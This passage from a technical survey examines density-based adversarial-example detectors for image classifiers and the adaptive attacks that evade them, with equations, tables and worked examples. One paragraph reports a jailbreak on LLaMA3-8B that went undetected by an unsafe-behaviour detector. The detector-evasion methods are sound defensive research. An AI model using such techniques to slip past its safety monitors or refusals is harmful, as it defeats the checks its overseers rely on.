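| DeepFool | 68.1% / 68.3% | 85.1% / 70.9% | 83.4% / 83.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 58.7% / 53.2% | 80.1% / 71.5% | 87.3% / 88.0% |

The 3.1% is far below chance, so the detector separated BIM examples from clean images almost perfectly but labeled the wrong group adversarial. The two figures for BIM add up to 99.9%, as they would if the detectors ranked the images in nearly opposite orders. A likely explanation is that FGSM examples looked less typical than clean images on these scores, while BIM examples looked more typical. The 96.8% should not count as evidence for a density threshold that rejects only low scores, because a logistic regression tuned on BIM can learn to reject images that look too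 typical, which such a threshold can't do.

The Mahalanobis detector did well on BIM even when Lee and colleagues had tuned it on FGSM, so it depended less on having seen the attack. It was weaker on DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which look for a short path across the class boundary. FGSM and BIM instead use a perturbation limit fixed in advance, which was large here. On the DenseNet, the average L∞ change (the change to the most altered pixel) was 0.21 for FGSM, 0.22 for BIM and 0.05 for Carlini-Wagner. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the FGSM and BIM changes are about seven times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255.

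Tuning mattered more in some other cases. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for DeepFool was 91.6% after tuning on DeepFool and 78.1% after tuning on FGSM. On the SVHN ResNet, it fell from 95.7% to 72.2%. Tuning on FGSM still requires adversarial examples, so none of these figures measures how well the detector would have worked if the defender had only clean images.

These results say little about the last hidden layer by itself. For DeepFool, Lee and colleagues plot the AUROC of each block of the DenseNet separately and point out that earlier layers often did better than the final features. They give exact numbers only for a different task, in which a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had to reject house numbers from SVHN. With 95% of CIFAR-10 images accepted, the detectors rejected the following shares of house numbers:

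| Score | House numbers rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Last hidden layer, with input change | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Several layers, with input change | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain last-layer score missed almost half of the house numbers. Changing the input before scoring helped about as much as adding layers, although it might not help equally against adversarial images. The table also shows that a small increase in AUROC can accompany a large increase in the rejection rate. AUROC rose by about four percentage points, from 93.9% to 98.3%, while the rejection rate rose from 54.5% to 92.3%.

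Lee and colleagues themselves confuse AUROC with detection rate in their introduction. They state that their method detects 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner examples on the CIFAR-10 ResNet while accepting 95% of normal images, but their results table lists 95.8% as the AUROC. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 95.8% would correspond to a detection rate of about 79% at 5% false positives and about 55% at 1%.

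### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a method that deliberately avoids the last layers. After long training, the representations of each class often gather tightly around the class average, a pattern known as neural collapse. The method builds on evidence that this collapse spreads backwards from the last layer. In the paper's plots, adversarial images gradually move away from their original class from layer to layer and end up close to the centre of the wrong one. There they look typical of the class that the network predicts, while a last-layer density detector relies on adversarial images looking atypical.

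They therefore measure the cosine similarity between an image and every class centre in the earlier layers, add up the similarities for each class and reject the image if the highest total is below a threshold. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 clean images and 10,000 adversarial ones from AutoPGD, an iterative gradient attack that adjusts its own step size, using 20 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The detector caught 80.3% of the attacks on a ResNet-20. On an ordinary ResNet-18, they report a detection accuracy of 82.8%. Setting the threshold required attack examples, because they chose the value that best separated clean images from adversarial ones, although they describe the method as needing no information about attacks.

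The paper reports no false positive rate, but its other results imply a minimum. In a second experiment, images that passed the detector kept the network's label, and the middle layers helped relabel the rejected ones. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.0% to 82.8% on the ResNet-20. Wrongly rejecting a clean image can lose at most one correct label, so if both experiments used the same threshold, the detector must have rejected at least 9% of the clean images. For the ResNet-18, where accuracy fell from 92.2% to 80.0%, the minimum is 12%. The true rates are probably higher, because the middle layers would still have labelled some of the rejected images correctly. The detection rate of about 80% therefore came with a substantial number of false alarms, even though none of the reported attacks took the detector into account.

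*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents another detector that uses several layers but does not estimate density. The detector compresses activations from several stages of a network into short vectors and uses a graph neural network to recognise adversarial inputs from the relations between them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train it on adversarial examples and then transfer it to a new classifier. They test it on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another dataset of small photographs, with four attacks that target the classifier and detector together. They report AUROC, which does not fix a single false positive rate. Across all the tests, the transferred detector had a higher AUROC than one trained from scratch on the new classifier, although training from scratch could do about as well when very little data was available.

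Replacing the classifier is less of a problem for density detectors than for detectors trained on attacks. The old representations become useless, but an engineer can fit a new density estimate using only clean images and one pass through the new network. A detector trained on attacks must either be adapted to the new classifier or retrained on newly generated attacks.

### The same distance applied to text

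Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, extend the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues to language. In the original score, a few corrupted training vectors can distort the class means and the covariance matrix, so they propose two estimators that address this. The first searches for the subset of vectors whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which tends to exclude outliers. The second leaves out individual corrupted coordinates and keeps the rest of the vector. Both allow the spread to differ between classes, and both are applied after a random projection to fewer dimensions.

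In one application, they distinguish answers written by people from answers written by language models. They pass each text through RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and measure how far the text's representation is from those of human answers. With the first estimator, the AUROC was 96.9% for text from ChatGPT-5.4 and 95.1% for the smaller ChatGPT-5.4 mini. For the smaller model, the detector caught 86.6% of the machine-written answers and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the human ones. On text from one of Google's Gemini models, it caught 83.4% but wrongly flagged 43% of the human answers.

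These figures show that distance in a language model's feature space can be informative, but how informative depends heavily on what the detector has to recognise. Nobody had altered the answers to make a classifier fail, so the figures don't measure how well the method detects adversarial text. The method also lets the user choose the layer instead of relying on the last one.

### What a rejection means when attacks are rare

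Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and rejects 5% of clean inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, it would reject 950 of the 1,000 attacks and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs. Only about 2% of the rejected inputs would be attacks, so a person reviewing them would check more than 50 for every attack found.

This hypothetical detector is better than most of those above. With normal scores of equal spread, 95% detection at 5% false positives corresponds to an AUROC of 99%. Moving the threshold of the same detector gives the following results per million inputs:

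| False positive rate | Detection rate | Attacks rejected | Clean inputs rejected | Share of rejections that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 1% | 83% | 832 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 579 | 999 | 37% |

A stricter limit on false alarms makes each rejection more likely to be correct, but the detector then misses more attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it misses over 40% of them, and most of its rejections are still false alarms. Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report at least the detection rate at 1% false positives, but readers can determine that rate for few of the experiments above. They also warn against reporting only a detector's accuracy. In this stream of inputs, a detector that never rejected anything would be 99.9% accurate.

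The low share of real attacks among rejected inputs matters most when each rejection triggers an investigation. If the system only refuses to label the input, the share of attacks among accepted inputs is more relevant. At the first threshold in the table, 50 attacks remain among 949,100 accepted inputs, or about one in 19,000, compared with one in 1,000 among all inputs. To achieve this, the system refuses one clean input in twenty.

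## What happens when the attacker knows about the detector?

An attacker who knows about a density detector looks for an image that the classifier mislabels and whose representation lies in a dense region. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets out the conditions for a fair test. The defender first finalises every detail of the defence. The attacker then uses those details to design an attack, limited only by the threat model, which specifies, for example, how large the perturbation may be. If the defender later changes the defence, the attacker may design a new attack.

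### Adding density to the objective

An attacker finds ordinary adversarial examples by following the gradient of the logits with respect to the pixels. The density score has such a gradient too, because the steps from the pixels to φ(x′) and from φ(x′) to the score are differentiable. For the kernel density of the predicted class, the gradient in feature space is

∇(−log s(φ)) = (2/σ²)(φ − a)

where a is the average of that class's training representations, each weighted by its kernel value at φ. A step against this gradient moves φ towards its nearest training points. Backpropagation then multiplies the gradient by the transpose of the Jacobian J to find the matching pixel changes.

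In the two-dimensional example, an attack that overshoots class A reaches (4, 4), where the density is about 10⁻¹¹. The weighted average of A's training points, with weights computed at (4, 4), is (0.5, 0.5), so with σ = 1 the gradient is (7, 7). Subtracting half of it moves the representation to (0.5, 0.5), where the logit of A is 1 and the density is 0.61. The image would keep its wrong label and pass the detector. A real attacker changes pixels rather than φ, so moving the representation this far takes many small steps and may exceed the perturbation limit.

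This search needs the logarithm because, at (4, 4), the gradient of the density itself is only about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ in each direction, too small to guide an attack.

The Mahalanobis distance is even simpler to attack. The gradient of its square is 2Σ⁻¹(φ − μₖ), and following it downhill leads to the class mean. Whatever the detector, the attacker can write the two aims as one objective:

minimise L(x′) + λ · g(x′), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

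Here L is small when the classifier returns the wrong label, g is small when the detector classifies the image as normal, and λ sets their relative weight.

### Kernel density on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner tested the kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues in this way. Their attack has no fixed limit on the perturbation and instead searches for the smallest one that works:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′))

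The term ℓ compares the logit of the chosen wrong class with the largest other logit. The added penalty is

ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log s(φ(x′)) − m, 0)

where m is the median of −log s over the training images. The penalty disappears once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images. The constant c balances both terms against the size of the perturbation.

They first produced an ordinary adversarial example without accounting for the detector, which usually caught it. They then started from that example and used the full objective to raise its density. Running the attack in two phases let them choose one value of c for changing the label and another for evading the detector.

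The attack worked, but it needed larger changes. The mean L2 distortion rose 86%, from 2.05 on the unprotected network to 3.81, and at that size people begin to notice something wrong with the digits. The attack may have changed the images more than necessary, because a detector that rejects 5% of clean images accepts densities well below the median. An attacker who stopped at that detector's threshold might succeed with less distortion.

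The attacker doesn't need the detector's own data. To save time, Carlini and Wagner used 100 randomly chosen training images to estimate the density during the search. In a separate test, the defender built the detector from 95% of the training data and the attacker estimated the density from the other 5%, which on MNIST is 3,000 images, or about 300 per digit. The attack succeeded with the same distortion. A kernel density is an average over training images, so a modest sample gives a similar average. But in this test the attacker had full access to the classifier and could compute φ exactly.

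Carlini and Wagner believe the detector helped on MNIST because it acts as a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features. If the kernel is narrow, distant training images add almost nothing to the score, so it depends mostly on whether the input has close neighbours in the predicted class. An image that has just crossed the boundary from 4 to 9 may have no close neighbours among the 9s. The attacker then has to change the image more to make its features resemble those of a real 9. Carlini and Wagner also point to earlier work in which an SVM with an RBF kernel, which they consider essentially the same method, defended MNIST effectively.

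On CIFAR-10, the attacker had no such gap to close. The unaware attack already raised the density of most images, so Carlini and Wagner did not run an adaptive one. Photographs of one class vary far more than handwritten copies of one digit, so being near some of them may be a weaker requirement, but nobody tested this directly. Carlini and Wagner also warn against relying on MNIST. Another detector in their study worked there only because the border pixels of the digits are almost always zero and a typical attack changes them.

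### Large changes that keep the correct label

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026, preprint) describes an attack that changes an image so much that people can't recognise it, while the network still gives it the original, correct label. A density detector should reject such an image because it looks nothing like the training data, even though it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

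The attack takes gradient steps that lower the classification loss for the correct label. If a step brings the image closer to the original than a chosen L2 distance, the attack pushes it back out. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still labelled every image correctly, with nearly full confidence, at an L2 distance of 16, which is roughly the size of the image content. In a pilot, five people recognised 85% of clean images but 8% of images at this distance.

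Borji first tested detectors against an attack designed without regard to them, with thresholds that rejected 5% of held-out clean images. A Mahalanobis detector on the last hidden layer rejected every attacked image at L2 distances of 1 or more. Thresholds on the softmax probability or on an energy score, which combines all the logits, rejected none.

He then added the Mahalanobis distance, weighted by λ, to the objective and kept the L2 distance at about 12. He measured detection with both the detector under attack and a second one he had fitted to different data.

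| λ | Images that kept their label | Rejected by the attacked detector | Rejected by the second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

A very small penalty was enough to remove all detection without weakening the attack. Only much larger penalties made the network lose the correct label. Borji concludes that the attacker needs to know only that the system uses a feature-distance detector, not the detector's parameters. This slightly overstates the result, because both detectors used the same network and the attacker computed gradients through it. Two large samples of the same features give similar class means and covariances, so lowering the distance under one detector also lowers it under the other. As in the 5% test on MNIST, the attacker needed access to φ but not to the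 detector.

Borji repeated the test with other detectors. One used a separate covariance matrix for each class and caught 95% of the images from the attack that didn't account for detection. It caught none from an attack that targeted only the detector with the shared matrix. Mahalanobis detection in an earlier layer did slightly better until the attack also targeted that layer.

A nearest-neighbour detector based on cosine similarity missed every attacked image, even without an adaptive attack. Like any detector that normalises representations, it ignores their length, and the attacked images' representations pointed in familiar directions. The attack may have lengthened the representations, but Borji did not report their length.

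The detector with separate covariance matrices appeared to resist the attack when Borji set its threshold on the same images he had used to fit it. It rejected 100% of the adaptive images at every λ, but it also rejected 77% of held-out clean images. A separate matrix for each class means estimating many more entries from fewer images, so the detector can fit those images very closely and make new ones look distant. When the threshold was set on held-out images, it detected none of the adaptive images.

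When the attacker did not know about the detector, the results also depended on the network. Borji trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, to 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector caught at most 50% of the attacked images on this network, and only 1% at an L2 distance of 1. In the adaptive test, a λ of 0.001 reduced detection from 43% to zero, and every image kept its label. The attacker had to choose λ more carefully than on the ResNet, because at λ = 0.02 only 66% of the images kept their label. Training a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples did not protect the detector either, as detection again fell from 100% to zero at λ = 0.001.

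None of these adaptive tests used ordinary small perturbations. An L2 perturbation of 12 is about seven times the largest that a limit of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10, so the attacker had much more freedom. The attacker's two aims were also compatible, since keeping the correct label and lowering the detector's distance both move the representation towards the original class. An ordinary attacker has to leave that class and reach a dense part of another one with a small change. Borji's detector caught 98% of ordinary adversarial examples from an attack that was not designed to evade it, but he did not measure how many it would catch if that attack were.

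*Learning to Verify* comes closer to that test. It reports attacks on a simplified Mahalanobis detector, which ignores correlations between features, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The detector did substantially worse than the paper's proposed verifier, which is trained against adaptive attacks. That training helped, but the verifier still missed 57% of the successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 while rejecting 5.6% of clean images, and it missed 96% when the attack had an L2 limit of 3.

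### When two aims compete

An attack on a detector can fail because λ was poorly chosen, and *TriScore* (2026) shows how much this choice matters. TriScore detects unfamiliar inputs by combining an energy score with probes of the decision boundary and a check that the output stays consistent when the image is transformed. The table gives the share of inputs that were both mislabelled and accepted on four networks, with the threshold set for 5% false positives.

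| Network | λ = 0 (unaware) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

With λ = 2, the adaptive attack on the RegNet succeeded on 17.6% of inputs, less often than the unaware attack. With λ = 0.25, it succeeded on 97.2%, so testing only λ = 2 would have understated its strength. TriScore does not estimate density in the last hidden layer, but the same kind of sum appears in attacks on detectors that do.

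Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* why a weighted sum can fail even after a search for the best λ. The attack may keep improving the detector's score long after the image has passed, while the classifier still returns the correct label. They call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses part of a limited perturbation on a goal it has already met. The best λ can also change during the attack, so that no single value works throughout.

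The first remedy is to pursue one aim at a time. At each step, the attacker targets the classifier if the label is still correct and the detector if the label is already wrong. This avoids wasted effort, but the two aims often require opposite changes, so each step may undo the last.

The second remedy removes the part of each step that would raise the detector's score. Suppose the gradient of the classifier's loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of the detector's score is (−0.8, 0.6). A small step against the first gradient moves the input towards the wrong label, lowering the loss by 1 per unit of step size, but it also raises the detector's score by 0.8. Subtracting the part of the first gradient that lies along the second leaves (0.36, 0.48). A small step against this direction lowers the loss by 0.36 instead of 1 and leaves the detector's score unchanged.

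Bryniarski and colleagues used these methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. With an L∞ limit of 0.01 and a 5% false positive rate, earlier attacks had success rates of 13% or less. The new attacks succeeded on 83% to 100% of images, which shows that a detector can appear robust because of the method used to attack it. One of the four detectors uses a second network trained on hidden-layer activations, and another compares activations with stored patterns, but none measures density in the last hidden layer, so the results don't give a success rate for attacks on density detectors.

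### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A successful attack proves that a detector can fail, but an unsuccessful one doesn't prove that it is robust, because the attacker may have chosen a poor objective, stopped too early or made a programming error.

Carlini and Wagner ran into this problem with the dropout test that Feinman and colleagues combined with density. The test still detected 60% of the adversarial examples from their first adaptive attack. The attack's objective included a detector score computed from softmax probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no constant c balanced the terms well. They replaced it with an objective that pushed many copies of the network, each with randomly dropped units, towards the same wrong label. The new attack fooled the defence 98% of the time.

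In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences published at major machine learning conferences. Almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but stronger attacks substantially reduced the robustness of every defence. Most of the new attacks were simpler than the original ones.

One defence used a separate detector for each class, trained to reject perturbed images of other classes. Its developers tested one version with an attack that maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. That score can rise without bringing the attack closer to success, because raising all the classes' scores equally doesn't change the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others. At a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 55% to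 37%. On a second version, which took the label from an ordinary classifier, it fell from 30% to 11%.

Tramèr and colleagues had reason to believe these last figures were close to the true values. The defence was simple, and nothing suggested that its gradients were misleading. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. After such checks, a failed attack is stronger evidence that a defence works, though still not proof.

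Another of their attacks does not require choosing λ and is directly relevant to density detectors. It targeted a defence based on the assumption that random noise changes the logits of adversarial images more than those of clean ones. The defence had a claimed detection rate of 71% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image of another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same logits. The attack always changed the label and reduced the detection rate to 17%, or to zero when the search included random noise. Sabour and colleagues had used the same idea on the last hidden layer, where a close match gives the image both a wrong label and a normal density.

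This attack may not work on every network. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it is hard to match the logits of an image from another class in networks trained on adversarial examples. They expected their attack to do poorly on such networks and left open how well the detector would work with them.

*A Few Large Shifts* found that each of its detection scores was generally weakest when an attack targeted it directly, so a detector may look more robust than it is when tested on examples made to evade a different one. Trying several attacks on each image reduces the risk of relying on a weak one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks succeed on different halves of the images, robust accuracy is zero rather than 50%.

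A detector with a high AUROC still needs an adaptive test. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives an example from language models, where a detector looks for unsafe behaviour. An attack that tried only to stop LLaMA3-8B from refusing succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests, and the detector flagged none of them. The AUROC compares scores from a fixed set of inputs, but an attacker can keep changing one input until it gets past the single threshold the detector uses.

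### Larger perturbations and limited access

A detector that attackers can evade can still be useful if it forces them to distort images more. On MNIST, the attacker needed 86% more distortion, and the changes began to show. On CIFAR-10, kernel density did not increase the distortion needed. The dropout test raised it about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still couldn't see the change. Bryniarski and colleagues evaded the four detectors they tested while staying within fixed perturbation limits. Visible changes also protect a system only if a person looks at the images, and many classifiers run without anyone watching.

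Defenders may also object that adaptive tests assume an unrealistic attacker, because many real attackers have no access to the model. The evidence here is more favourable to the defender, but it depends on what the attacker lacks. Keeping the detector's data or parameters secret gave no protection in the tests by Carlini and Wagner and by Borji. Keeping the network secret would be a greater obstacle, because the attacker could no longer compute φ or its gradients. A system that takes its features from a published network doesn't have this protection.

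An attacker without access to the network can train a substitute and hope that adversarial examples made on it also fool the original. Tramèr and colleagues report that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, since networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly in their internal representations. These differences should matter especially for density detectors, because an image in a dense region of one network's feature space may lie in a sparse region of another's. Borji's images also transferred poorly between networks. At an L2 distance of 12, a VGG-11 kept the original label for 50% of the images made on the ResNet-18, and the ResNet-18 kept it for only 23% of those made on the VGG-11. But these images had to keep their correct label despite a very large change, and ordinary adversarial examples often transfer better. On MNIST, 90% of Carlini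 and Wagner's adaptive examples against the dropout test also fooled a model trained on different data, and allowing 15% more distortion raised this to 98%.

An attacker who can send images to the system may not need a substitute network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that attacks using only the final label can do as well as gradient attacks if they run long enough. If the system tells users when it rejects an image, the attacker also learns the detector's decision. Limiting queries would slow such an attack. None of these experiments measured how many queries it takes to evade a density detector on the last hidden layer, or how often an attack on it succeeds when the attacker has only a substitute network.

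## Do retrained features or additional layers make the detector harder to evade?

Defenders have tried to make density detectors harder to evade by retraining the network so that each class fills less of the feature space, also monitoring earlier layers, and training the network on adversarial examples.

### Reverse cross-entropy

Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, kept the kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues and changed the loss that trains the network. Ordinary cross-entropy, −log p_y, rewards a high probability for the correct class y and ignores how the wrong classes share the rest. Reverse cross-entropy rewards equal probabilities for the wrong classes:

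L(x, y) = −(1/(K − 1)) Σₖ≠y log pₖ(x)

This loss is lowest when the correct class has probability 0 and every wrong class has probability 1/(K − 1), so the network learns to rank the correct class last. After training, Pang and colleagues reverse the sign of every logit, which turns the network into an ordinary classifier.

Suppose there are three classes and the trained network gives the correct one a probability of 0.02 and the others 0.49 each. Reversing the logits replaces each probability with its reciprocal, rescaled so the three sum to one. The reciprocals are 50, 2.04 and 2.04, so the final probabilities are 0.92, 0.04 and 0.04.

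Adding the new term to ordinary cross-entropy would also even out the probabilities of the wrong classes, but it would train the network to give the correct class less than its full probability. The reversed network doesn't have this bias. Pang and colleagues prove that if its training outputs are within a small error α of their targets, the final probabilities of any two wrong classes differ by at most 2α²(K − 1)².

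Classes with equal probabilities have equal logits, and the logits are linear in φ(x), so the loss pulls each class towards a thin flat set in feature space. With three classes and two units, this set is a half-line. If the weight vectors of the classes are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and all offsets are zero, the first class gathers along the positive horizontal axis. The shortest route from (3, 0) to the second class's region is 2.60 units long and ends at (0.75, 1.30). That point is 1.30 units from both classes' half-lines, so a detector can reject it. An attacker who stays on the half-lines has to travel 3 units to the origin and then outwards to the second class's training points.

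The sets are less thin in a real network. Making nine wrong logits equal imposes eight linear conditions, which leaves 56 directions free in a layer with 64 units. The kernel density has to detect unusual representations in those directions, as it would in any network.

The new loss did not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 mislabelled 7.02% of clean images, compared with 7.13% after ordinary training. It mostly helped the detector against attacks that ignored it. The AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were:

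| Attack | Ordinary training | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| BIM aimed at the least likely class | 84.2% | 93.9% |
| JSMA | 85.8% | 95.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2, high confidence | 75.4% | 91.8% |

The 95.3% for the ordinary network is surprising because Lee and colleagues got less than 60% with kernel density and the same type of attack, also on accurate CIFAR-10 networks. Kernel density evidently does not always fail when the network is accurate and the attack is L2, and the choice of bandwidth may matter more than the earlier comparisons suggested.

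Reverse cross-entropy also reduced the risk of false alarms from harmless noise. On the ordinary network, noisy photographs had different densities from clean ones, and the detector could not tell the noisy photographs from some adversarial images. After training with reverse cross-entropy, noisy and clean photographs had similar densities.

Pang and colleagues then ran the adaptive attack that Carlini and Wagner had designed for kernel density. The attack searches for the smallest change to an image that gives it a wrong label and a density no lower than the median of the training images. Pang and colleagues measured the change as the root-mean-square difference per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

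| Dataset and training | Average change | Attacks that reached the median density |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 17.1 | 99% |
| MNIST, reverse cross-entropy | 31.6 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.3 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, reverse cross-entropy | 3.9 | 88% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed three times as much distortion but still usually succeeded. Pang and colleagues describe the noise on the retrained networks as "macroscopic" and argue that a person could filter out such images. This is plausible for MNIST, where the change has an L2 norm of about 3.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, but on CIFAR-10 the norm is about 0.85, half the maximum under a limit of 8/255 per value.

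On MNIST, 77% of the attacks missed the density target, but this figure may overstate the protection. The target was the median density, which is stricter than a detector's usual threshold. The attack also had no limit on the size of the change, so it could in principle have turned each digit into a clean digit of another class with an above-median density. Suitable images therefore existed, and the search failed to find them.

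In a further test, Pang and colleagues required the wrong class's logit to exceed all others by at least 5. No attack then reached the median density on either dataset, whichever loss was used to train the network. They concluded that it is difficult to fool a density test and a confidence test together. But clean images with high confidence and above-median density presumably exist in every class, so the search probably failed here too.

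They also gave the attacker a ResNet-32 as a substitute for a ResNet-56. Fewer than 15% of the resulting CIFAR-10 examples and fewer than 50% of the MNIST examples changed the target network's label. The attacks on density transferred poorly even though the two networks had very similar structures.

### Fixed centres for the classes

Reverse cross-entropy gathers each class's representations into a thin set but doesn't fix where they lie along it. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to pack each class around a single point. They argue that the softmax cross-entropy loss works against this because it depends only on differences between logits. A network can keep lowering the loss by moving representations further out, which spreads them over the feature space.

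Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss has no softmax:

L(x, y) = ½ ‖φ(x) − μ_y‖²

Pang and colleagues fix a centre μₖ for each class before training. All centres have the same length, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. With ten classes and a length of 10, every pair is about 14.9 apart. An image gets the label of the centre nearest its representation. Fixing the centres prevents a degenerate solution in which every centre and every representation is zero.

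Pang and colleagues base their argument for robustness on earlier theory, which found that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an ordinary one. Because CIFAR-10 has a fixed set of images, they bring the representations of those images closer together. They expect each point near a centre to then have enough neighbours for the network to learn a reliable label there.

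In the experiments, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was only slightly lower with the method (92.7%) than with softmax (92.9%). Under an untargeted gradient attack with 50 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the network still labelled 24.8% of images correctly, compared with 3.6% for softmax. With randomly placed centres, it labelled 18.4% correctly, so most of the gain came from compactness and a smaller part from the spacing of the centres.

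Pang and colleagues adapted their attacks to the new loss. The untargeted version pushed φ(x′) away from the correct centre, and the targeted version pulled it towards the centre of a chosen wrong class. They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs on randomly perturbed inputs, to check whether the network seemed robust only because its gradients were obscured. As they increased the number of random perturbations per step from 128 to 8,192, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, approaching the accuracy under the gradient attack. They took this as evidence that the robustness was real.

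Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy to less than 0.5%, with nearly the same perturbation limit. They first noticed that the largest logit was usually close to 0 and the others close to −200. Softmax then gives the wrong classes such small probabilities that attacking the cross-entropy loss works badly. Dividing all logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They succeeded by minimising ‖φ(x′) − μᵢ‖² directly, without using softmax, for each wrong class i in turn.

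Tramèr and colleagues state that the original evaluation included no adaptive attack, but Pang and colleagues' targeted attack minimised the same distance and left 26.6% of images correctly labelled. Trying every wrong class probably explains part of the difference, because an attack that fails with one target class may succeed with another. Neither group tested this. The untargeted version has a clearer weakness, since φ(x′) can move away from the correct centre without getting closer to any other.

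This network labels every image, so the result is not a detection rate, but it suggests that an attack could also evade a density detector on the same features. The attack moves φ(x′) towards the centre of a wrong class, where that class's training representations are densest, so a more successful attack gives the image a more normal representation. Tramèr and colleagues did not report the final distances, so we don't know how many of their examples could pass a density threshold.

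### Rejecting by three layers

Sotgiu and colleagues left the network unchanged and added detectors to earlier layers. They had observed that even a small perturbation can make an adversarial image indistinguishable from images of the target class at the last layer. An earlier layer may still show signs of the original class.

Deep Neural Rejection trains one SVM with an RBF kernel on each of three layers. These are the last three layers on MNIST, and the last layer and two earlier ones on CIFAR-10. Each SVM gives one score per class, so with ten classes the three SVMs produce 30 scores. A fourth SVM with an RBF kernel, the combiner, takes these scores as input and computes a final score for each class. The system rejects the image if no final score exceeds the threshold θ.

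The combiner can reject an image that no single layer would reject. Suppose an earlier layer's scores favour "cat" while the last layer's favour "dog". Each set of scores may be ordinary on its own, but few training images produce the combination, so the combiner's kernel values are small, and so are its class scores.

To attack the system, Sotgiu and colleagues minimise

Ω(x′) = s_y(x′) − maxⱼ sⱼ(x′), where j runs over the wrong classes

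subject to a limit on ‖x′ − x‖. The attack lowers the correct class's score and raises the best rival's, and leaves the reject output out of the formula. This objective can be negative when the attack has failed. If the correct class scores 0.1, the best rival 0.2 and θ is 0.3, then Ω is −0.1 and the system rejects the image. Continued minimisation should eventually lift the rival above θ, provided that the attack doesn't get stuck first.

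With both systems set to reject 10% of clean images, the three-layer Deep Neural Rejection slightly outperformed the last-layer Neural Rejection on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both failed at larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, for L2 perturbations between 0.1 and 1, Deep Neural Rejection rejected fewer images but was more accurate, because it less often mislabelled the images it accepted.

In FADER, Crecchi and colleagues reduced the computation the three-layer detector needs by replacing its SVMs with small RBF networks. On CIFAR-10, this cut the number of stored reference points from 25,555 to about 1,000. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 89.2%. Robustness stayed comparable, so FADER makes the detector more efficient but not harder to evade.

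In Crecchi and colleagues' experiments, the attack often stopped inside the reject region, where the gradient was almost zero. An RBF kernel with width parameter γ has the value exp(−γd²) at distance d, so the magnitude of its slope is 2γd · exp(−γd²). At a distance of 5, this is about 10⁻¹⁰ for γ = 1 and 0.08 for γ = 0.1. They therefore computed the gradients on a copy of the detector with a smaller γ and used the resulting images to attack the original.

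### A repaired attack on Deep Neural Rejection

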